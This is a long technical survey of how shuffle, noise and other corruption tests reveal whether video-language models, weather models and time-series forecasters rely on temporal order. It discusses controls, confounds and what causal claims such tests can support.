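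Thirty-five benchmarks broke before the models received any visual input, 27 broke on a single frame or captions, and 15 broke on shuffled frames or a short extract (a continuous tenth of the video). The other 38 did not break at any level. On the 51 benchmarks that had results for both tests at the last level, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy with shuffled frames and 78% with the short extract. Most of these benchmarks therefore require much of the video but depend little on the order of its frames.

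A benchmark about recognising objects doesn't need to depend on temporal order, but 15 of the papers claim that their benchmarks test temporal reasoning. Six of those 15 benchmarks kept over 90% of their accuracy under shuffling. However, seven of the 15 reached the last level of controls, and six of those seven lost at least a quarter of their accuracy under shuffling. At least five of the six that kept their accuracy had therefore probably already failed an easier control. Their main problem may be that the answer can be worked out from the wording or a single frame, which the shuffle test alone would not have revealed.

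The percentages kept are ratios of raw accuracy, so they have the chance-level problem described earlier for the AUC. On LongTimeScope, a benchmark of very long videos, the model kept 106% of its score under shuffling, but its accuracy with 32 frames was only 16%, and guessing gives 17%. The captions are also a weaker control for order than they seem, because they preserve the order of events if the model receives them in their original sequence. A benchmark that can be solved from captions may therefore still need order.

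### Pairs that differ only in order

*RTime-QA* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which every answer depends on frame order. It pairs each of 639 short videos with a reversed copy, using events that look plausible in both directions, such as tying a shoelace. Each question appears with both versions, with the same text and four options, but the correct option differs. The main score, paired accuracy, counts a pair only if the model gets both answers right, so random guessing gives 1/16, or 6.25%. A model that always gives the same answer to the same set of frames, whatever their order, scores zero.

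They ran the controls on three open models. The table gives accuracy in percent and breaks it down by direction only for the strongest model, Qwen3.8-27B.

| Input | Qwen3.8-27B, forward | Qwen3.8-27B, reversed | Qwen3.8-27B, paired | Qwen3-VL-8B, paired | InternVL3.5-14B, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 frames in order | 86.5 | 75.6 | 66.8 | 34.9 | 34.1 |
| 32 frames shuffled | 41.0 | 29.0 | 7.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
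| First and last frames | 55.7 | 39.5 | 18.2 | 4.8 | 13.6 |
| No frames | 51.5 | 30.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Shuffling cut paired accuracy from 34.1–66.8% to 3.4–7.4%, about the level of guessing, so these models clearly can use frame order. Pairing also makes the loss much easier to see. Under shuffling, Qwen3.8-27B kept 47% of its accuracy on forward videos alone, but only 11% of its paired accuracy. Without any frames, it answered half of the forward questions correctly because it could guess the usual direction of an event. The same guess is wrong for the reversed copy, so it gets no credit when the score requires both answers to be correct.

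Pairs can also reveal that a model ignores order, which an ordinary shuffle test cannot. VideoLLaMA3-7B gave the same answer to both copies for 92.5% of the questions, although the correct answers always differ, and its paired accuracy was 1.5%. Other models do well on these questions, so flawed questions don't explain the low score.

Even when a task needs temporal order, a model may only need to know which of two frames came first. Qwen3.8-27B scored higher with just the first and last frames in the right order than with all 32 frames shuffled. Liu and colleagues therefore selected 428 questions that are hard to answer from those two frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used to build the benchmark or choose these questions, had a paired accuracy of 92.4% on the full set and 61.7% on the selected questions.

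*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 pairs of separate clips with nearly identical content, such as a person shaking a cup and a person holding it still. Each pair comes with two questions whose answers swap between the clips, and a model scores on a pair only if it gets all four answers right. Guessing gives 6.3%, and people score 98.2%. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 46.3% with ordered frames, 3.0% with shuffled frames, 4.5% with one frame and 1.5% with the text alone.

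Because most of these clips are separate recordings, a model could tell them apart by small differences in lighting or posture, without using temporal information. The low scores on one frame and on shuffled frames suggest that such differences did not help GPT-5.

GPT-5's ordinary accuracy, which counts each answer separately, fell from 77.3% to 49.6% under shuffling. That is no better than guessing, although it is 64% of the original score.

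### Order sensitivity as a paired difference

Most researchers have to work with existing questions, which rarely come in such pairs. They can still compare each question with itself. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video—Language Models About Time?*, give a model every question in three conditions: ordered frames, the same frames shuffled, and no frames, which they call blind. Their measure of order sensitivity is:

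Δ = (1/n) Σ (c_ordered − c_shuffled)

Here n is the number of questions, and c is 1 if the model answers a question correctly in that condition and 0 otherwise. The 95% interval comes from resampling whole videos, much as a block bootstrap resamples stretches of windows.

In a study published in October 2026, they examined what video models learn from reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. They trained four open models on different mixtures of data and tested them on synthetic videos of colliding objects and on two sets of real videos. Of 41 intervals for order sensitivity, 38 included zero. The other three were positive and all came from versions of one model, Qwen3-VL-4B. About two of the 41 intervals would exclude zero by chance alone, so the evidence that any of these models benefits from frame order is weak.

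It is also no evidence that they don't. Sadhu and Cooper point out that an interval containing zero "is not an equivalence result", meaning it does not show that the two conditions give equal accuracy. Their median interval was 10.2 points wide, so a real effect of several points is still possible. To argue that order makes no practical difference, a researcher should choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and check that the whole interval lies inside it. If shuffling changes whether the model is right on 10% of the questions, and the gains and losses cancel, an interval of ±2 points requires about 960 independent questions, whereas the test on synthetic videos had 105.

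The average change can also be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If shuffling turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, Δ is zero, although order affected 20 answers. Reporting both counts avoids this problem. Some answers will probably change in each direction even if the model doesn't use order meaningfully, so a second shuffle gives a baseline for how many answers change between two arbitrary orders.

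The blind condition changes how one interprets the training itself. These are the accuracies of two models on the synthetic videos, before and after training on questions about such videos:

| Model | Ordered | Shuffled | No frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before | 37.1% | 40.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after | 41.9% | 42.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, before | 16.2% | 20.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, after | 35.2% | 22.9% | 24.8% |

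Training raised the 8B model's score by 4.8 points with ordered frames (interval −5.6 to 15.1) and by 10.5 points with no video (interval 0.9 to 20.6), so it evidently taught the model something that doesn't depend on the video. Before training, both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing when they were given no frames, so part of what they learned may be how to reply in the required format. Sadhu and Cooper list this as one possible cause, along with learning which answers are common and reasoning from the text.

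The 4B model also gained 20 points without any video, but after training it scored 12.4 points higher with ordered frames than with shuffled frames, where it was close to guessing. The 19-point rise in its accuracy on ordered frames does not by itself show how much of the gain had to do with order.

### When shuffled frames still show the order

Even if shuffling has no effect, the model may still be reasoning about time. Sadhu and Cooper caution that the physical states visible in shuffled frames can reveal their original order. If one frame shows a whole egg and another a broken one, a model can work out which came first. Order sensitivity therefore measures only the benefit of receiving the frames in order. The reversed pairs in *RTime-QA* avoid this problem because both directions are plausible and contain the same frames, so the visible states can't reveal which version the model received.

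In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from unchanged scores. They shuffled the frames of facial-expression videos and tested eight vision-language models, which handle both images and text, on two datasets. Qwen2.5-VL's F1 score, averaged over emotions, went from 0.245 to 0.251 on one dataset and from 0.455 to 0.453 on the other. They call such results "definitive evidence" that the model treats a video as an unordered set of frames.

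The control is to run the same test on models that use order. Two vision-only classifiers, MAE-DFER and HiCMAE, lost 15% to 16% of their F1 scores on both datasets when the frames were shuffled. Order evidently matters to some models on these videos, so the questions alone can't explain why the vision-language models lost so little.

This comparison is useful but uneven. Agarwal and colleagues trained the vision-only classifiers on videos from the same datasets, whereas the vision-language models had no such training. A model could follow the order of frames without having learned how that order relates to emotions in these clips. The vision-language models also received only about one frame per second, while the brief expressions that Agarwal and colleagues consider most informative last a quarter to half a second. If the sampling had already dropped those expressions, shuffling the remaining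 frames would remove little useful information.

Results from *RTime-QA* make the strong conclusion harder to defend. Qwen3-VL, one of the eight models, did not do worse on the larger emotion dataset (0.551 to 0.554). But a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL fell from 34.9% to 4.4% when Liu and colleagues shuffled videos whose questions require order. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the contrast suggests that Qwen3-VL can use order and did not do so for emotions.

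Frame order also does not account for most of the difference between the two types of model. On the smaller dataset, HiCMAE scored 0.335 with shuffled frames, higher than seven of the eight vision-language models scored with ordered frames.

### Event records that hardly need order

The same problem arises with records of events, such as bank transactions or hospital measurements. *EBES* (Osin, Udovichenko and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on seven real datasets of this kind, two of ordinary time series, and a synthetic one that simulates a pendulum. They shuffled all but the last event in each test sequence. A GRU, a type of recurrent network, lost between 0.1% and 4.5% of its score on the real event records and between 47% and 76% on the other three datasets. The paper concludes that order is "less critical than expected" in real event records.

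Their best control is a small network that receives only summaries of each record, so it cannot use order. It came within 5% of the best model on most of the real event datasets. The gap was wider on Taobao, an online shopping dataset, where the control's AUC was 0.659 and the best model's was 0.713, making its advantage over guessing a quarter smaller. On the pendulum data, the control got 18.6% right, compared with 77.7% for the best model.

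As with TG-CNN, the hospital-admission model described earlier, a large drop in performance does not show that the task needs order. ConvTran, a model built for time series, lost 29% of its accuracy on a retail dataset when the events were out of order. It was then much less accurate than the network that uses only summaries.

The shuffle in *EBES* left each event's timestamp in place, so a model could still recover the order. On the pendulum data, shuffling did not lower the accuracy of a Transformer without positional encodings. Its accuracy was 65.8%, far above that of the network without order, presumably because it could read the time of each event from the timestamp. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning timestamps according to each frame's new position. The conclusion about real event records still holds despite this problem, since a GRU that Osin and colleagues retrained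 on shuffled events without timestamps lost at most 1.5% on those records.

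## Ruling out other reasons for the result

Even when a task needs temporal order, corrupting the input can raise the error by far less or far more than the model's reliance on order would suggest. The model may shrink the signal when it rescales the corrupted window, or it may predict so poorly on intact input that corruption can't make it much worse. Other explanations are just as plausible, and a researcher can usually check each with a few extra runs.

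### Averaging over many past values

Independent noise does little harm to a forecast that averages many values, because the errors largely cancel. Suppose a linear forecast gives the past values weights w₁ to w_L. If each value receives independent noise nᵢ with mean zero and variance v, the forecast's error changes from e to e + Σwᵢnᵢ. Its square is:

(e + Σwᵢnᵢ)² = e² + 2eΣwᵢnᵢ + (Σwᵢnᵢ)²

The middle term averages to zero because the noise is unrelated to the clean error. In the last term, products of two different noise values also average to zero, which leaves only the squares:

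expected rise in MSE = v(w₁² + … + w_L²)

The squared weights add up to 1 for a forecast that copies a single value, and to 1/k for one that averages k values.

A seasonal series might have a variance of 1, with 0.8 from a cycle that repeats exactly and 0.2 from random variation. Noise at α = 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. A forecast that copies the last cycle has a clean error of 0.40, with 0.2 from the random part of the future value and 0.2 from the random part of the copied value. Averaging the same point in the last seven cycles instead cuts the copied value's contribution to 0.2/7.

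| Forecast | Clean error | Error with noise | Rise | Error after full shuffle | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the last cycle | 0.400 | 0.650 | 62.5% | 2.000 | 400% |
| Average of 7 cycles | 0.229 | 0.264 | 15.6% | 1.143 | 400% |
| Average of 28 cycles | 0.207 | 0.216 | 4.3% | 1.036 | 400% |
| Mean of a long window | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 1.000 | 0% |

The first three forecasts depend entirely on the season. Yet when noise is added, the one that uses the most history appears to rely on it least. It is then hard to distinguish from the mean forecast, which ignores the season.

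A full shuffle over a long window separates them. It turns the values that a seasonal forecast uses into random draws, so the error rises from 0.2 + 0.2/k on clean input to 1 + 1/k, which is five times as large for any k.

Another control is to add the same noise to every cycle, so that averaging over cycles can't cancel it. The error then rises by 0.25 for each of the three seasonal forecasts. That is an increase of 62.5% for the copy, 109% for the average of seven and 121% for the average of 28, which reverses the order of the models. Because this noise repeats with the same period as the season, it adds a false seasonal pattern to the window instead of just obscuring the true one.

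Dividing the rise in MSE by v gives a rough estimate of the sum of squared weights. For MODE at its longest horizon, this sum is at most 0.19 if the units were standardised, which is consistent with averaging at least five values. But a cautious forecast that uses only the last value, multiplied by 0.4, would also have a sum this low (0.16).

### Inputs unlike the training data

Training only determines how a model behaves on the kinds of input it has seen, and a corrupted window may be very different from all of them. This difference, called distribution shift, can raise the error even if the model made little use of the property that the corruption removed.

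Suppose two successive temperature readings are always equal in the training data. These three forecasts then give identical results on clean input:

- the last reading
- the average of the two readings
- ten times the last reading minus nine times the one before

Independent noise with a variance of 0.25 raises the errors of the three forecasts by 0.25, 0.125 and 45.25. The third forecast is very sensitive to any difference between the readings, but the clean data never contain such a difference, so this sensitivity doesn't make it more accurate on them. A training procedure therefore has no basis in the data for choosing among the three. Ordinary regression on nearly identical inputs is prone to large weights of opposite sign.

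Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, criticize methods that permute a variable and rerun the model, including Breiman's permutation importance. When variables depend strongly on each other, permuting one creates combinations that the model has rarely or never seen, and its predictions for them can be badly misleading. Neighbouring values in a time series often depend very strongly on each other, so the criticism fully applies to shuffled windows. Mase, Owen and Seiler, in *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data*, add that some of these combinations are physically or even logically impossible, and recommend a measure of importance that uses only real observations.

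Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find that the result of removing part of an input can be influenced by the model's prior, meaning what it tends to predict when the input contains little information, and by the random seed that set its starting weights. A researcher can therefore check the result by repeating the test on several copies of the model trained from different seeds. If the copies have similar errors on clean input, but corruption raises those errors by 20% in one copy and 200% in another, the test is mostly measuring how each copy happens to extrapolate.

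*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of distribution shift. The researchers corrupted the fixed maps of land and sea, soil type and ground height that a model called Aurora receives along with the current weather, and its forecasts failed. But when they trained a small version of Aurora without any of these maps, it produced stable weather with realistic seasons. The original model had been trained only with maps that stay the same from day to day, so any corruption took its input outside the training data. Although the original model needs its usual maps, its failure doesn't show that forecasting requires the information in them.

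Retraining can address distribution shift, but it produces a different model. To test the original model, the researcher can instead build the corrupted window from real data, for example by replacing its older half with the same hours from another week. Each half is then realistic, and only the join and the connection between the halves are unusual. If the error rises about as much as it does when the older half is shuffled, strange-looking input probably isn't the main cause.

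The other control is a corruption that looks odd but should do little harm. Adding 0.1 to every second value and subtracting 0.1 from the rest creates a zigzag that few real series contain. The zigzag leaves the trend and the daily cycle easy to see, and should raise the MSE of a seasonal repeat forecast by only 0.01. If the tested model's MSE rises far more than that, the model probably handles unfamiliar input badly.

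### Noise in the training data

Distribution shift can also hide reliance, because a model that met noise during training finds it familiar. For a linear model, the effect is easy to calculate. Training on inputs with noise of variance v means minimising:

clean MSE + v(w₁² + … + w_L²)

The noise test measures the second term, so training with noise directly teaches the model to do well on the test.

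Suppose a model predicts each value in the seasonal series from earlier by multiplying the value one cycle before it by a single weight, w. Its MSE on clean data is 1 − 1.6w + w², which is lowest at w = 0.8. With noise of variance 0.25 in the training data, the best weight drops to 0.64.

| Training data | Weight | Clean error | Error with noise | Rise | Error after full shuffle | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
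| Clean | 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.520 | 44% | 1.640 | 356% |
| Noisy | 0.64 | 0.386 | 0.488 | 27% | 1.410 | 266% |

Both models use only the same past value. The one trained on noisy data appears more robust mainly because its forecasts stay closer to the mean, which slightly raises its error on clean data. Its smaller weight on that value also reduces the effect of shuffling, though after shuffling both models do far worse than forecasting the mean.

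Before comparing models, a researcher should check whether any model's training added noise, masked values or shuffled time steps. Ordinary sensor noise in the training data has the same effect as deliberate noise. The comparison is fairer with a corruption that was absent from every model's training.

### Models that clean up their input

A neural network can filter noise better than a linear average, removing much of it before it affects the forecast. Lehmann and colleagues tested this in several weather models that forecast by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. They added Gaussian noise to each variable in the starting weather, with the same standard deviation as the variable itself (α = 1), and compared the resulting forecasts with those from the clean start.

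Aurora and another model, SFNO, removed most of the noise and produced realistic weather. Over the first ten days, the difference between the noisy and clean forecasts shrank as the noise disappeared, then grew as the two forecasts drifted apart into different weather. In a third model, GraphCast, the difference grew exponentially from early on. When the noise was ten times as strong, the difference still settled at a stable level in Aurora but quickly diverged in SFNO. Aurora even recovered realistic weather when started from a picture of a cat.

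The result of a corruption test on such a model depends on when the researcher measures the damage. Near the bottom of the V, the difference is small because the model has filtered out the noise, which does not mean that the model ignores its starting weather. Much later, the difference is large, but it mostly reflects how much two unrelated weather sequences usually differ.

The models could also filter out the noise without using patterns over time. They divide the globe into cells about 25 kilometres across, and real weather usually changes little from one cell to the next. A value that differs sharply from all its neighbours is therefore probably noise, and a model can detect it from a single moment. The models' tendency to blur fine detail gives this explanation some support. At the end of two-year forecasts, both Aurora and SFNO had less small-scale variation than real weather for most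 variables.

Realistic output also doesn't prove that information about the starting weather has survived. Lehmann and colleagues started both models five times from pure noise and got five different sequences of plausible weather. For surface variables, the sequences differed from one another about as much as the weather in the training data varies. A forecast from a noisy start can be compared with these pure-noise forecasts. If it is much closer to the clean forecast than they are, some information about the starting weather got through.

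For an ordinary forecasting model, a simpler control is to smooth the noisy window with a moving average, then apply a basic forecasting method such as the seasonal repeat. If this does as well as the neural network, smoothing is enough to explain why the network's error rose only slightly.

### Noise that lowers the error

Sometimes the corrupted input gives better forecasts than the clean one. In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection Prompting*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models with no special training in forecasting to continue a series written out as digits. Before writing out the numbers, the researchers added Gaussian noise with α between 0.001 and 0.05, much weaker than in most corruption tests. They repeated this several times with fresh noise and used the median of the forecasts.

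On ETTh2, a dataset from the same family as ETTh1, they tested nine language models at five noise levels. Noise improved the forecasts in 42 of the 45 combinations. The table shows three of the models, which are all from 2023 or 2024:

| Model | α = 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +22.8% | −2.2% | +11.0% | +29.4% | +3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +62.7% | +63.0% | +13.7% | −4.0% | +16.0% |
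| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.1% | +1.9% | +0.8% | +3.6% | +3.1% |

Yin and colleagues argue that the noise makes a model rely on the underlying pattern instead of superficial features of the digits. If so, a fall in error could mean that the model relies more on temporal patterns, the opposite of what a researcher would normally conclude.

The evidence for this mechanism is weak. The paper's mathematical argument concerns the average signed error (the forecast minus the target), which noise can reduce simply by making forecasts lower, even if they end up further from the truth. The improvements are also inconsistent across noise levels. Noise at α = 0.005 or α = 0.02 would be barely visible on a graph, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 63% with one and got worse with the other. Chance probably accounts for some of this variation.

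For a linear forecast, independent noise can never lower the expected squared error, because it adds the noise variance v times the sum of the squared weights, which can't be negative. Averaging forecasts from many noisy copies shrinks this increase toward zero but can't make it negative. A real improvement must therefore come from a nonlinear response or from something else that changed along with the noise. One possibility is the way the numbers are written. In an illustration by Yin and colleagues, noise turns 46 into 46.074, so the model receives five digits instead of two.

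A good control would use the same number of digits and the same number of forecasts for the clean and noisy input, and repeat both tests enough times to measure chance variation. The researcher should also test much stronger noise or shuffled values. A model that uses the order of the values should get worse at some point, even if a little noise helps it.

### A lost level or last value

If a corruption also changes the average level of a series, the researcher can restore it by choosing suitable replacement values or by shifting the whole window afterwards.

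The last value is harder to protect, because almost every reordering moves it. Three runs can show how much it matters:

1. Swap the last value with a randomly chosen earlier one, and leave everything else in place.
2. Shuffle everything except the last value.
3. Shuffle the whole window.

If a model forecasts the next 24 hours by persistence, the first run changes all 24 predictions and the second changes none. If it uses a seasonal repeat that copies the previous day, the first run normally changes only one prediction, while the second can change the other 23. The full shuffle harms both kinds of forecast, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

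These runs would also test whether the Linear model of Zeng and colleagues used only the latest exchange rates. If it did, shuffling only the earlier rates should eliminate most of the increase in error seen when all the rates are shuffled.

Keeping the last few values in place is usually better than keeping only the last one. In a shuffled window, the last true value often follows a very different one, and a model that follows the most recent slope would extend this false jump into the future. If the error falls steadily as more values are kept in place, the number at which it matches the error on unshuffled input shows roughly how many recent values the model uses.

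### Other inputs with the same information

A model may lose little from a corrupted history because another input contains the same information. An early example is the model in *A Long-term Dependent and Trustworthy Approach to Reactor Accident Prognosis* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), which predicts the water level and coolant temperature in a nuclear reactor after a pipe breaks and coolant escapes. Its inputs are the first 100 seconds of sensor readings and the size and location of the break, and its predictions extend to 2,000 seconds.

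Li and colleagues added noise to the past readings, from a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels (α = 0.01) down to 15 (α = 0.18). The spread of the forecast errors barely changed for either quantity, although the average error in the water level shifted noticeably. They had trained the model on simulated readings without added noise, so familiarity with noise can't explain the stable spread. When they removed the size and location of the break, the average error and the spread both clearly grew with the noise.

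The two extra inputs, the size and location of the break, mattered so much because they were all that varied between the simulated accidents. Every simulation started from the same steady state, so these inputs determined nearly everything that followed, and the sensor history could add little. In real accidents, the reactor's starting state would vary and the diagnosis of the break might be wrong, so the history would probably matter more.

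*Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, the solar-power study described earlier, corrupted the weather forecast for the next 24 hours but left the previous 72 hours of power output clean. It examines what the models used instead with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. In one example with clean input, two measures of future sunlight accounted for 92% of the attribution. Across 250 test cases, strong noise reduced the share of the future weather inputs by a median of 39.1 percentage points. The share of past power rose by 12.8 points, other weather variables by 18.3, and known physical quantities such as the sun's position by 5.4.

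This suggests that corrupting the weather forecasts understates how much the models use them when they are accurate, because other inputs partly make up for the loss. But the figures are shares that add up to 100%, so past power can gain share just because the weather inputs lose it, without having any more influence than before. The drop in the noisy inputs' share is also surprising, because in a linear model with fixed weights, noise makes an input's values more extreme and so increases its share. The drop therefore indicates either that the models respond nonlinearly or that they were refitted to noisy data, and only a nonlinear response would show how a fixed model behaves.

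The date can also make the history redundant. Lehmann and colleagues started Aurora and another model, AIFS, with the real weather of 1 January 2021 but gave them the date 1 June. Within days, both predicted June temperatures. A small version of Aurora trained without the date lost the seasonal cycle and settled into a steady state. So corrupting the starting weather would do little harm to Aurora's seasonal cycle, which comes from the date.

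Giving the model two conflicting inputs like this shows which one it follows, but not how much it uses each when they agree. The combination of January weather and a June date also never occurs in the training data. To find out whether the history matters, a researcher should compare three runs: one with only the history corrupted, one with only the other input corrupted, and one with both corrupted. If the rise in error with both corrupted is much larger than the other two rises added together, the model was probably using each input to make up for the loss of the other.

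### Classes that respond differently

In classification, the result can depend on which class a corrupted input resembles. For example, a model might detect brief faults in a machine's vibrations and output "no fault" when it detects none. Shuffling breaks up the fault, so the model misses it, but its outputs for healthy machines stay correct. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90% if 90% of the machines are healthy, but to 50% if only half are, even though the model relies on the shape of the fault equally in both cases.

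Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found such differences in real data. They tested attribution methods, which estimate how much each time step contributed to a model's answer. For each series, they replaced the steps a method ranked highest and, separately, those it ranked lowest, and recorded how much more the first replacement reduced the model's confidence than the second.

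On FordB, a dataset with two classes, replacing steps with Gaussian noise gave an average difference of 0.182 for one combination of network and attribution method. A second score, which penalises differences between classes, was only 0.026. With equal numbers in each class, these two figures imply a difference of about 0.34 for one class and 0.03 for the other. The less sensitive class hardly responded to any of the six types of replacement tested, including zeros and local averages.

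Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to associate the replacement values with a particular class. The effect depended on the replacement value, which supports this. When they replaced steps with constants from −2 to 2, the effect on FordB was strongest near 0.5, and negative constants generally gave poor scores once they penalised differences between classes. A direct check is to give the network a series containing only the replacement values and see which class it chooses.

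In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, the same researchers (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) then ran an experiment in which they knew where the informative part of each series was. They generated series of 150 steps of random noise and added one feature, such as a pulse or a sine wave, at a random position. The feature was either twice as tall or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. They scored each attribution method on how well it located the feature and on the effect of replacing the steps it ranked highest.

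The two scores often disagreed. The methods located the feature better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the replacement test gave better scores for class 0 in six. Within each class, the correlation between the scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

A default answer doesn't explain this pattern. Removing a tall pulse should make a class 1 series look more like class 0, while removing a short pulse from a class 0 series should hardly make it look like class 1. The replacement test should therefore have found larger effects for class 1. The networks may have reacted to the replaced patches themselves, which would be another case of distribution shift. The location score is also imperfect because it counts the whole feature as informative. A network can recognise a sudden change of level from its edges alone, and an attribution method that correctly highlights those edges would get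 a low score.

In a corruption test on a classifier, it helps to report the loss of accuracy for each class separately, along with how often the model chooses each class before and after corruption. If accuracy falls sharply for one class but not the other, and the model assigns nearly all the corrupted inputs to a single class, this suggests that it is giving a default answer. Averaging accuracy across classes with equal weight at least keeps the result from depending on how common each class is.

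## Deciding what causal claim the result supports

Researchers draw at least four conclusions from a rise in error, each stronger than the last. This table uses the example of a model that forecasts electricity demand less accurately when a researcher shuffles its input window.

| Claim | In the example | What it needs beyond the claim above it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the corruption | Shuffling raised this model's error on these windows | A fixed model, unchanged targets and enough repeats to rule out chance |
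| Use of the property | The model uses the daily cycle | Evidence that losing the cycle raised the error, and not something else that the shuffle changed |
| Source of an advantage | The daily cycle is why this model beats another one | Evidence that the gap between the models closes when neither has the cycle |
| Cause in the world | Yesterday's demand drives today's | An intervention on demand itself, or data that can stand in for one |

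*Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* found that shuffling the input hurt forecasters built from language models no more than it hurt simplified versions without the language model. This is evidence about whether the language model adds anything, but it doesn't show whether the forecasters use order, because shuffling could have made both versions much less accurate. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) bases its argument on this study, but reports that shuffling barely changes the forecasters' predictions and takes that as evidence that they don't really compute over time.

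### What the experiment establishes

The test is an experiment, and it supports the claim that the corruption raised the error. Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, calls an intervention ideal if it completely determines the probabilities of the variable it acts on, as a coin flip does when it decides which patients get a drug. If the variable and an outcome are still associated after an ideal intervention, the variable is a cause of the outcome. A corruption is an ideal intervention when the variable is the whole look-back window, because the researcher sets every value in it. The test even has an advantage over a drug trial, because a researcher can run a forecaster on both the original and corrupted versions of the same window, while each patient gets only the drug or the placebo.

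Corruption is preferable to a purely correlational study because it changes the input and leaves everything else the same. Suppose a researcher notices that a model is most accurate on strongly seasonal series. Those series may be easier for every model, so the correlation is weak evidence of how this one works. Corruption also needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on a commercial model that outsiders can only query, and it can be used in the same way on a linear model and a Transformer.

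The result supports only a narrow causal claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses interventions inside language models, but its point also applies to corrupted inputs. If a model's behaviour changes when a researcher changes part of it, that shows the intervention matters under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the mechanism, or that the effect will appear on other inputs.

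Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the set of explanations that the tests so far cannot distinguish. After a plain shuffle, the class includes the explanations that the model tracks the daily cycle, that it copies the last value, and that it breaks on unusual input. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A well-chosen control can separate the explanations in the same way.

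### One corruption changes several things

Shuffling the input always changes more than the daily cycle, so a rise in error doesn't by itself show that the model uses the cycle. In a causal graph of the test, arrows run from the corruption to each property of the window that it changes: the cycle, the trend, the last value, the size of the jumps between neighbouring values, and how closely the window resembles the training data. Each property has an arrow to the forecast, and the forecast has an arrow to the error, so only one of the paths from the corruption to the error goes through the daily cycle.

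Philosophers of causation call such an intervention fat-handed, since it is like pressing one key with a hand that covers several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a drug that does nothing, while the act of taking it helps patients through the placebo effect. Patients who take it recover more often, though not because of the drug. The article sets out four conditions, explored by the philosopher James Woodward, for an intervention on X that is meant to reveal X's effect on Y:

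1. The intervention alone determines X.
2. It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. It is not itself the result of something that affects Y by such a route.
4. It leaves Y's other causes unchanged, apart from those on the route through X.

If X is the daily cycle and Y is the error, a random shuffle meets the first and third conditions, since only chance decides the new order, but it doesn't meet the other two.

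Scheines distinguishes a fatal form of the problem from a manageable one. If the intervention affects Y through another variable that researchers can measure, they can solve the problem by comparing cases in which that variable has the same value. The last value in the window is such a variable. Researchers can hold it fixed, or use only the shuffles that leave a similar value at the end. If the intervention affects Y directly, no such comparison helps. Strangeness is closer to the fatal form, because nobody has a reliable measure of how strange a window is for a particular model.

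A daily cycle is a feature of the readings, so removing it means changing them, and many different changes would remove it. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, studied this problem for measured variables that are functions of one another. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* illustrates it with total cholesterol, which combines types that act differently on the heart. Two treatments can bring a patient to the same total and have different effects on heart disease, so "the effect of total cholesterol" has no single value, even without confounding or random error. Similarly, noise and a partial shuffle can both reduce a series' autocorrelation from 0.9 to 0.7 but raise a model's error by different amounts. A researcher should therefore state which corruption produced the result, as well as which property it changed.

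### The contrast the researcher wants

The effect of a temporal pattern is the difference in error between inputs that differ only in that pattern. Write e(p, r) for the model's average error, where p is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if it is gone, and r is 0 if everything else about the window is as it was and 1 if it is as the corruption leaves it. Then:

- Wanted effect: e(0, 0) − e(1, 0)
- Measured rise: e(0, 1) − e(1, 0)

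The measured rise equals the wanted effect plus e(0, 1) − e(0, 0), the cost of the side effects once the pattern has gone.

The input for e(0, 0) is often impossible to build from real recordings, but synthetic data make it easier. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, argue that changing observed values has no clear meaning as an intervention on a trend or a cycle, and that researchers should intervene on the process that generates the series. They change one parameter, such as the wavelength of a cycle, and keep the other parameters and the random noise the same, so any change in the forecast is due to that parameter.

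Jander and colleagues tested two large pretrained forecasters, Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5, on six kinds of series, with 50 noise sequences each. One of their conclusions shows that even a clean intervention needs a suitable outcome measure. On first-order autoregressive series, both models forecast values near zero for the next 200 steps unless the coefficient was 0.98. These nearly flat forecasts are correct. With a coefficient of 0.6, for example, the best forecast shrinks to under 1% of the last value within ten steps. The researchers estimated the autoregressive coefficient of the forecasts, got high values even when the true coefficient was low, and inferred that the models overestimate persistence. But the estimates may be high only because a forecast is smoother than the series it predicts.

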